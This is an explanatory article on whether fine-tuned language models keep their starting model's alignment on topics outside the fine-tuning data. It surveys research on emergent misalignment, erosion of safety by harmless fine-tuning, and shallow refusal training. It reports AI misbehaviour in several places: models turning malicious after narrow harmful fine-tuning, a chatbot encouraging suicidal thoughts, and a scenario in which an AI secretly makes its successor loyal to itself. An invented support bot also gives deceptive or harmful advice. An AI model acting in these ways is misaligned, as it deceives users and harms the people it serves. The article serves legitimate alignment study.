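# Do a fine-tuned model's answers on topics outside its fine-tuning data reflect the base model's alignment?

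## What exactly is being asked?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on a limited set of examples, usually to give it a new task or style. For example, a bank might fine-tune a model on complaint letters. The fine-tuned model will still answer questions on topics the letters don't cover, such as cooking or divorce. Those answers may come from the base model, the fine-tuning, or some combination of the two. The question is how far they reflect the base model's alignment. Alignment here roughly means the degree to which a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend, by telling the truth, taking care over harm, and not working against its users or developers.

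As worded, the question is still too loose to test. "Base model" has two common meanings, and "a topic outside the fine-tuning data" is vaguer than it looks.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

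Midtraining, a stage on selected documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, used another 100 billion tokens. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the material is usually more specialised than web text and includes a lot of code and mathematics. The Allen Institute also deliberately included instruction data and traces of step-by-step reasoning. So a checkpoint with "Base" in its name may already have learned from some assistant-like text.

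In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example answers, and each training step makes the tokens of those answers a little more probable. The plain form of this objective has no term for questions outside the dataset, so any change in the answers to them is a side effect that has to be found by experiment. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the smaller Olmo 3 assistant, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs. Developers call these later stages post-training. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, they took about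 nine days, compared with 47 for all the training before them.

People who adapt a model for their own use often choose LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction to them, made of far fewer numbers than the weights themselves. The correction is a separate file, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that it behaves unpredictably on any checkpoint other than the one it was trained on.

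### Two meanings of "base model"

A laboratory may turn a newly pretrained model into an assistant by running SFT on a couple of million conversations. The base model is then the pretrained-only model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses "base model" in this sense. The question in this case is whether tendencies the model absorbed from books and web pages persist through the assistant training and show up in its answers on topics the conversations didn't cover.

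Suppose a broadband company builds a support bot by fine-tuning a finished assistant on 5,000 of the company's support chats. The company will also call the model it started from the base model, but a laboratory has already put that model through SFT, preference training and probably reinforcement learning. Those stages shaped much of how it behaves on topics the chats don't cover. The company needs to know whether one developer's alignment work survives another's customisation. Evidence about the laboratory's case is of little help here, because a model could keep tendencies from pretraining and lose its later safety training, or the reverse.

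Both usages are well established. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that OpenAI is now winding down, uses the term as the broadband company does. The base model can be one of OpenAI's own models or one that the customer has already fine-tuned. The guide asks for at least ten examples, reports improvements from 50 to 100, and suggests logged data as one source, so the support-chat case is ordinary. Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, has a "base_model" field on its model information pages. Its *Model Cards* documentation illustrates the field with Zephyr 7B β, a finished assistant, while the *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* lists Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained-only model, as Zephyr's base. Someone tracing a model fine-tuned from Zephyr back to Mistral would therefore find "base model" used in both senses, with nothing to mark the change.

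Research papers can also be unclear about which kind of model they started from. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes its two open models as instruction-tuned, but it links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are Meta's and Mistral's names for the versions without assistant training. If the links are right, the experiments on those two models did not measure the loss of an assistant's safety training.

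"Starting model" is a safer term for the checkpoint from which a fine-tuning run begins, whether or not it has already had assistant training. The distinction matters even within one laboratory. The Allen Institute, for example, began SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct from a checkpoint it had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

### Why a pretrained-only model has no single character

A pretrained-only model continues whatever text it gets, in whatever voice fits the text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses prompts that contain no instructions. When the prompt is a Reddit thread that ends with a username and a colon, the model writes that user's next comment. When it is a log of a chat between a person and an AI that ends with the person's label, the model writes the human side.

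Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author keeping track of the characters in a story. They call the characters personas; *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A developer can make an assistant one of the characters by writing a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model fill in the Assistant's turn. One early prompt put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Presumably, if the assistant in those samples had been devious, the model would have written a devious reply. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the assistant at this stage as "pure roleplay".

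We can say how aligned a pretrained-only model is only after specifying which persona it is playing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the "distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours" that a pretrained-only model draws on when a prompt conditions it to act as a particular persona. This is written p(behaviour | persona prompt), and p(behaviour) without a persona is not a useful quantity.

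To measure the prior for an AI, they began each prompt by telling the model that it was an AI, then gave it one of 4,174 scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to itself. Small changes of wording can shift the results of pretrained-only models a lot, so they averaged over eight versions of each question, using four layouts with the two options in both orders. They also trained a model on stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a special symbol. When they prompted the model to be that entity, it chose misaligned actions less often than an ordinary comparison model. They treat this as some evidence that other characters can have their own priors. This evidence is weak because they had also removed most writing about AI from that model's training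 data, and removal alone lowered the rate of misaligned actions in their main experiment.

Assistant training gives a model a much steadier character, but the prompt can still affect its answers. Tice and colleagues put their questions to existing assistants with different system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. Meta's Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action 44% of the time with no description of its role, and 19% when the prompt called it a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The same change made almost no difference for Olmo 3 7B (15% and 13%). A figure for base alignment, meaning how often the model gives aligned rather than misaligned answers before fine-tuning, is therefore incomplete without the prompt format used.

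### Default responses and uncovered topics

A default response is the answer to a plain question, with no special instructions, examples or pressure in the prompt. If a customer of the broadband company asks the support bot whether ibuprofen goes with wine, the reply is a default response. It no longer counts as one if the customer first pastes in a role-play script or keeps pushing for forty messages. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a long conversation in which a simulated user in distress gradually drew Llama 3.3 70B away from its usual assistant persona, until the model encouraged thoughts of suicide. Such failures are serious, but they show how well a persona holds up under pressure. Fine-tuning could leave default responses unchanged and still make the model more likely to fail under pressure, so default responses and behavior under pressure need to be measured separately.

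Strictly speaking, a default response is also a range of possible answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues ran one safety benchmark five times on the same model, and the scores differed enough to affect what a researcher might conclude.

Coverage is harder to define. A topic is covered if the fine-tuning examples address it, but an uncovered topic can still be close to the data in subject, format or attitude. For the broadband company, a question about a rival's router is close in subject. A question about roasting a chicken is close in format if it is typed into the same chat window in the same short style. A question about whether to admit a mistake at work is close in neither subject nor format, but it may be very close in attitude if the company's agents routinely dodge blame in the chats.

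*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a case where the fine-tuning data and the behavior it affected were similar only in attitude. The researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, with no assistant in them, and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant. A keyword search for "AI" would have suggested that the data didn't cover the assistant's conduct.

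The opposite mistake is to think the fine-tuning data cover a topic when they don't. The SFT data that Tice and colleagues took from Olmo 3 include more than 100,000 safety examples, but most of these concern misuse, such as toxic text or help with something dangerous. The researchers' own questions concern AI systems that deceive people or seek power, a mismatch they note.

### Four possible outcomes

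Suppose the agents in the broadband company's chats have one bad habit, which is that they politely invent a delay when a customer wants to cancel. No chat mentions families or driving. Someone asks the bot: "My father is 82 and won't stop driving. How can I put his car out of action without him noticing?" Before the fine-tuning, the model advised against doing this in secret and suggested talking to the father's doctor.

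Under inheritance, the answer keeps the starting model's tendencies because the starting model had them. In that case, the bot replies, "I wouldn't do it behind his back. His doctor can refer him for a driving assessment, and he may take it better from them." An unchanged answer doesn't quite establish inheritance, since the fine-tuning data might have taught the same advice, or nearly any assistant might give it.

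Spillover is a change that carries the content or attitude of the fine-tuning data into other topics. For example, a model fine-tuned to invent delays about broadband contracts might advise someone in a family argument, "Tell him the garage is waiting for a part, and that you'll let him know when it comes." Marks and colleagues discuss a much more dramatic case, in which models that learned to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people.

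Erosion is a general weakening of earlier alignment training that does not follow the content of the new data. In this case the bot answers, "Disconnect the battery or pull the fuel pump fuse. Either will stop it starting." The answer doesn't resemble the support chats, but it lacks the caution the bot had before. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which two finished assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose instructions.

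The last possibility is a joint effect, in which the starting model determines how the new data generalise. Say the company fine-tunes a different assistant on the same 5,000 chats, and it replies, "Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry this is such a worry. Please talk to his doctor before you touch the car." The agents' courtesy has carried over to the new topic but their dishonesty has not, whereas the same chats led the original assistant to produce the story about the garage. Neither the chats nor the starting model alone would have been enough to predict the result.

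One fine-tuned model can show several of these at once on different topics, which is a reason to distrust any single overall score.

### Why the answer matters

Developers usually run their safety reviews on the model they release, but much of the public uses a version that someone else has since fine-tuned. A census in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. If fine-tuned models generally inherited the base model's alignment, careful reviews of those four models would largely cover the derivatives too. If fine-tuning eroded alignment, models would need retesting after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data. If the result depended on the starting model and the dataset together, the fine-tuned model would need its own review even when both had passed theirs. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-meaning developers are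 unaware that the model they deploy may be less safe than the one they started from.

The evidence so far counts against relying on a fine-tuned model to inherit the base model's alignment. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 100 models, including medical and legal models already in use, and reports that harmless specialist fine-tuning changed safety scores substantially. The same model often improved on one benchmark and got worse on another, and the starting model's scores did not predict the outcome. Some of this inconsistency may come from how safety is measured. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent replies to safety prompts, that automated judges are unreliable on such replies, and that the conclusion about fine-tuning can depend on the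 benchmark or judge.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a rule that could be adopted before the science is settled. A developer's safety document would apply only to the exact checkpoint it describes, and anyone who fine-tunes that checkpoint would have to update or replace the document with new evaluations. The broadband company would have to test its bot with questions about elderly drivers, or another topic equally far from broadband, before releasing it to customers.

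## How can training on one topic change answers on another?

A language model uses one set of weights for all topics. When the broadband company trains its bot to invent a delay for customers who want to cancel, each training step changes weights that the bot will also use when someone asks about an elderly father's car. The effect on the answer about the car can range from nothing to a complete reversal. There is a formula for the effect of a single small step.

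### The effect of one training step

Suppose one step trains the model on a prompt x, with y as the desired next token, and we want to know what happens to its answer to a different prompt x′. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect into three factors:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of each possible next token after x′, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

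G is the error on the training example, the model's predicted probabilities minus the right answer. If the company's example continues with "delay" and the model gave that word a probability of 10%, the error is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the minus sign in the formula means that training raises the word's probability. If the model had already given "delay" 99%, the error would be only −0.01, so training on that word would change the model's answers very little, including those on other topics.

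K measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two prompts respond to changes in its weights. A prompt's gradient lists how a tiny change in each weight would alter the scores of the possible next tokens, and K multiplies the two prompts' gradients together. K is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they depend on different ones. It can also be negative, in which case raising a token's score after one prompt lowers it after the other. Theorists call K the empirical neural tangent kernel.

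A measures how sensitive the model's current output distribution on x′ is to changes in token scores. It converts those changes into changes in log-probabilities, taking into account that probabilities must add up to 100%. A token that already has a probability of 99% can hardly rise further, however much its score increases.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on a 4 makes the network more confident about other 4s, but also a little more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look similar. Its predictions for digits that look quite different from a 4 barely change. They then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Throughout supervised fine-tuning, the probability that a model would answer one training question with the example answer to another kept rising. They offer this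 as an explanation for a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from another.

At the first training step, all three factors are calculated with the starting model's weights. The dataset supplies the prompts and target answers, but the starting model determines which answers on other topics change and by how much. So even after one step, any change on topics outside the dataset depends on both the dataset and the starting model.

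### Three topics and two weights

A small invented example shows what K does. Suppose a model represents each question by two numbers, φ, and has two adjustable weights, w. The log-odds of an aligned answer are w·φ, the sum of each number times its weight. Log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to aligned rates of 12%, 50% and 88%.

The weights start at (2, 2), and fine-tuning on the cancellation chats moves them to (−2, 2). The second weight doesn't change because the trained topic's second coordinate is zero, which makes that weight's gradient zero.

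| Topic | φ | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Aligned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: cancelling a contract | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 88% → 12% |
| Related: the father's car | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 94% → 60% |
| Unrelated: ibuprofen with wine | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 88% → 88% |

In this model, K is the product of two topics' φ. K between the trained topic and the father's car is 0.6, so the log-odds there fall by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. K between the trained topic and ibuprofen is zero, so the log-odds there don't change.

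The chats don't mention cars or medicines, so both topics are outside the fine-tuning data. The ibuprofen answer was safe only because this model happens to represent it separately from cancellations. Nobody could have found the 0.6 by reading the chats.

The change in the aligned rate also depends on where it starts. If the log-odds on the father's car had begun at 6, an aligned rate of 99.8%, the same fall of 2.4 would have left the rate at 97%, and few testers would have noticed. An answer can therefore look inherited from the base model even though fine-tuning lowered its log-odds as much as it did for an answer whose aligned rate fell sharply.

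### Why a small edit can spread

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, gives a geometric argument that training a model on a few new examples often changes its other outputs too, even when the model has billions of weights. Each training example has directions in the space of weights along which a small move changes the model's output on that example. Combinations of these directions make up the fine-tuning tangent space, and gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights almost entirely within it. In the example above, this space is the single direction (1, 0).

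The next step is to take some other population of questions and ask how strongly the answers to them respond to movement within that space. Awasthi and colleagues define the tangent-space overlap, γ, by the smallest such response over all directions in the space. If even the smallest response is well above zero, fine-tuning has no way to fit its examples without moving the other answers. Their main theorem puts a floor under the damage:

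mean squared change elsewhere ≥ constant × γ² × mean squared change on the training examples

For the father's car, γ is 0.6. The squared change in log-odds is 2.4² = 5.76, which is 0.36 times the squared change of 16 on the trained topic.

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models normally train on log-probabilities. It also assumes that training fits the examples while the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change, which theorists call the lazy regime, and that there are far fewer outputs to fit than weights. Taken literally, that last condition fails for the broadband company. With 5,000 chats of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 50 billion output scores, more than the number of weights in many open models. The floor also gets weaker as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the least responsive direction and a larger dataset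 has more directions that could be the least responsive.

Awasthi and colleagues experimented on toy models, the largest of which had one attention layer. They trained each model on two artificial populations of inputs, changed the labels on 32 examples from the first, and measured how far predictions moved on the second. As they raised the number of directions the populations shared from none to all six, the average movement in the attention model rose from about 0.006 to 0.149. In another test, they spread the second population further out from the first by making the inputs larger, and predictions on it moved more as the distance grew. This result is less surprising given the larger inputs, because predictions on larger inputs move more after any change in the weights. They call their account a plausible explanation for language models that still needs testing on real ones.

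### Similarity to the model and similarity to a reader

Calculating K for every pair of prompts in a large model takes a lot of compute. Comparing the prompts' activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads them, takes less and can serve as a substitute. A weight's gradient depends partly on the activations that reach it, so prompts with similar activations tend to have a larger K.

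Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this kind of similarity predicts spillover. They started with finished assistants and recorded their activations on 822 chatbot prompts and on the prompts of a harmful dataset, such as bad medical advice. After fine-tuning, the chatbot prompts that had been closest to the training data got the most malicious answers. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same assistants before fine-tuning. They grouped the prompts in batches of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer for each model, which probably makes the correlation look stronger, but other layers showed the same pattern.

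They also rewrote datasets to change the format but not the content. For instance, they turned a piece of bad medical advice into a programming function that returned the same advice. On average, data in code format produced about half as much broad misalignment as the same data in advice or chat format did. For the model, the advice version was evidently closer to the ordinary questions in the test.

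However, similarity in the starting model leaves much unexplained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the model's answer to each question would be afterwards, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation. They point out that the starting model can't be the only factor, because the questions that get misaligned answers vary with the harmful dataset used for fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, as would be expected if a single update moved both.

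### Where the approximation fails

The formula covers one step, and a fine-tuning run may take thousands. Adding up the steps is simple only if K stays roughly constant. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, cites evidence that K stays nearly constant when language models are fine-tuned. But Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, stress that this isn't guaranteed. Their upper bound on the error of the constant-K approximation grows with training time, and they penalize movement away from the starting weights to keep the error small.

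Training can also change the features, the φ in the example. If fine-tuning shifted the model's representation of the ibuprofen question from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.87), the new weights would give an aligned rate of 68%, even though K was zero at the start. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. In its setting, training on a harmless task begins at right angles to the directions that matter for alignment, so the first-order formula predicts no harm. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions. Early in training, the guaranteed loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by sixteen. The proof assumes that the gradient turns in this way and that alignment is concentrated in a few directions where small moves do a lot of damage.

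Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide evidence that gradients at the start of fine-tuning can predict erosion poorly. After they fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with almost none before. The results were similar whether they chose the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random set. They point instead to a change during training. In the last layer, refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. But safety training had made refusals far less sensitive to such changes in most layers, which fits badly with Springer and colleagues' picture. The formula therefore seems to predict spillover from strongly slanted data better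 than it predicts erosion by harmless data.

Sampled text causes a different problem. The whole-reply version of the formula tracks the probability of a fixed reply, taking each token's probability given the earlier tokens in that reply, but a deployed model writes those earlier tokens itself. If fine-tuning makes "Disconnect" a little more likely than "I wouldn't" as the opening of the reply about the father's car, the rest of the answer will follow from that opening, so a small change in probability produces completely different advice. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, where the training answers also change at every round.

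### Drift penalties and mixed-in data

A drift penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. Training settles where moving further would increase the penalty more than it would improve the fit to the new data. How well this works depends on what the penalty measures. Awasthi and colleagues penalised the distance between the old and new weights in their toy models. The weights moved much less, but there was still a lot of spillover where the overlap was large, because the penalty shortened the movement without changing its direction.

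Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) had more success penalising changes in the output probabilities, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter assistant on bad medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions rose to 19.8%. With a penalty on the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the figure was 1.6%. Misaligned answers to medical questions fell much less, from 51.7% to 35.8%. They calculated the penalty only on the training prompts, so it reduced misaligned answers to general questions indirectly, by limiting how much the medical answers changed. Similarly, in the three-topic example, if a penalty stops the weights halfway, at (0, 2), the misaligned rate is 50% instead of 88% on the trained topic, and 17% instead of 40% on the father's car.

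Such a penalty applies to the learning the customer is paying for as well as to harmful drift. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. It got 30–38% of the answers right after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The penalty did no damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

Mixing general data into the fine-tuning set changes the direction in which the weights move. Suppose the broadband company adds enough aligned answers about the father's car to hold that topic at 94%, while the cancellation chats still lower the cancellation topic to 12%. The weights that do both are (−2, 5), which are 5 units from the starting point. The original fine-tuning moved the weights only 4 units but affected the car topic more. The model can fit both sets of examples because it has a second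 weight to adjust. If it represented the two topics identically, no weights could do so.

In the medical experiment, adding 5% of ordinary, harmless instruction data cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 4.4%. Kaczér and colleagues reduced this to 1.5% by choosing examples that an aligned model predicts well and deliberately misaligned models predict badly. The formula's G is small on these examples at first, so training on them changes the model little until it starts to drift. Neither method reduced misalignment on medical questions, so the model still learned what was in the dataset.

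The added data must also resemble whatever the developer wants to keep. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing as little as 1% of pretraining data into the fine-tuning data stopped a model from forgetting its pretraining set. This helps preserve general knowledge, but web pages may do little to preserve an assistant's later safety training. *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision* (Clarke, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a limited set of alignment examples was not enough by itself to prevent spillover. An added example preserves only the answers with which it has a large K, so the company could mix in questions about families and medicines, and its model's answers could still get worse on a topic nobody thought to include.

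## Is fine-tuning a surface change or a deep one?

Researchers use "deep" and "shallow" for at least five different things, and the same change can be deep by one measure and shallow by another. A common view is that fine-tuning changes only a model's manner. If so, the model's answers on topics outside its fine-tuning data would mostly reflect the base model.

### Five meanings of "deep"

| Meaning | What a researcher would measure |
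|---|---|
| Breadth | How many topics get different answers |
| Reach | How far into an answer the change extends |
| Representation | How much the model's internal activations change |
| Weight change | How large the change in the weights is, and what rank it has |
| Reversibility | How much of the change further training undoes |

Whether fine-tuning changes a model's answers on topics outside the fine-tuning data is a question of breadth. The other four are useful here if they help predict breadth, which they often don't.

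A very small weight change can have very broad effects. The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A rank-1 LoRA responds to one pattern in the activations that reach a layer and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, a rank-1 change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants on narrow sets of harmful advice and found that a single rank-1 LoRA was enough to produce misaligned answers to general questions. Similarly, in the three-topic example in the last section, fine-tuning changed one weight, and the answers about the father's car changed along with those about cancellations.

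A low-rank change can also be large. Even a rank-1 change can have any size, because training can multiply its one direction by a large number. We can therefore infer little about what fine-tuning did to a model from the small size of its LoRA file, which only reflects how much storage the change needs.

A change can also affect nearly every topic and have little to do with alignment. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned small assistants on two sets of school-style questions answered by a single letter or by yes or no. Some of the models then answered questions about crime and violence with a single character too. The format changed very broadly, but we can't tell from a reply of "B" whether the model has become more willing to help with a crime.

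### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that alignment is superficial goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a few good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained-only model into an assistant.

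"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained. The researchers used 1,000 examples, taking 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The fine-tuned model could also hold a conversation, although the 1,000 examples contained no dialogues.

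Zhou and colleagues mostly used "alignment" to mean being a useful assistant. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model answered 80% safely, but only six out of ten of those with malicious intent. So the experiment supports the claim about helpfulness much better than it supports any claim about values.

A more basic problem with inferring a shallow change from a small dataset is that even a short instruction can have broad effects. A model that followed the eight-word instruction "always take the company's side against the customer" would answer differently on a great many topics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection, that studies of this kind show superficial methods can achieve some alignment but don't measure how much of ordinary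 alignment training is superficial.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model, which had only been pretrained, the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The differences also shrank as the answer went on.

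They then tried to get the same behaviour without further training. Given a system prompt and as few as three sample answers, models that had only been pretrained matched or beat some assistants from the same families trained with SFT, or with SFT and reinforcement learning.

A serious weakness of the token comparison is that the pretrained-only model never has to write its own answer. At every position, it continues text that the assistant has already written. Suppose two models would open their replies about the father's car with "Disconnect" and "I wouldn't", and differ in nothing else. If the careful reply is 60 tokens long, including two for its opening, the models would agree on 58 tokens in the comparison, or 97%. If each wrote its own reply, they would give opposite advice. Counting tokens also gives "not" the same weight as "Hello".

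The best current version of the hypothesis avoids some of these problems by making a narrower claim. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program may have access to a model's weights, θ:

C(task at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ

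The program can contain training examples, a LoRA or a prompt, so the definition allows three older arguments for the hypothesis to be compared by program length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program on their own need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. For some tasks, the researchers reached strong performance with programs of 151 kilobytes. Models that had only been pretrained could also reach strong scores, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while far shorter programs were enough after post-training.

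Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model's honesty or caution comes from pretraining. A short program could also still have a broad effect, since 151 kilobytes would hold about 25,000 words of English.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

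Lin and colleagues found that the tokens alignment training changes most include those used in refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) focused on refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal.

Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained-only Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When its reply was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught both models to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making such an opening more likely.

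To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the assistant's next-token probabilities with the pretrained-only model's at each position in a fixed set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper. People who write example answers don't start with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

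This helps to explain how fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise dialogues, the share of the 330 requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged later ones, the share was only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The erosion depended on the starting model as well as the data, since fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without the penalty raised its share only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

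Safety training can be made deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The model then differed from the pretrained-only model much further into its answers, and later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safety less. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still undo the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting safety examples in stages also extends the effect of training further into the answer. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, compared with 3.3 for a standard form of preference training.

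A model's safety training may also look shallower from its outputs than from its internal activations. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and read the activations at that marker. The further into the answer they placed it, the easier it was to tell from the activations that the content was harmful. The signal was much weaker in the activations at the answer's own last token. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful while continuing to write it.

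These results concern refusals, which is the main reason not to generalise from them. A refusal has a stock opening, and changing the opening changes the whole reply. The good answer about the father's car isn't a refusal of that kind, and an assistant that misleads a customer about a contract may open with the same words as an honest one. Training that affects honesty would have to change something further into the answer, and Qi and colleagues didn't test that. They do note that safety can be deep in other ways, including how well it survives later training.

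### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that alignment training moves a model away from its pretrained behaviour and that further fine-tuning tends to move it back, an effect they call elasticity. If they are right, the broadband company's bot would drift on topics its chats don't cover, away from the assistant the company chose and towards the pretrained-only model that the assistant came from.

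Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. Imagine one model that compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂. Somebody adds a little new data, and the model now compresses both of the old datasets slightly worse. According to the main theorem, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

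rate of damage to D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ ÷ size of D₂) × rate of damage to D₁

If a model has a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further fine-tuning degrades its alignment on the order of a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

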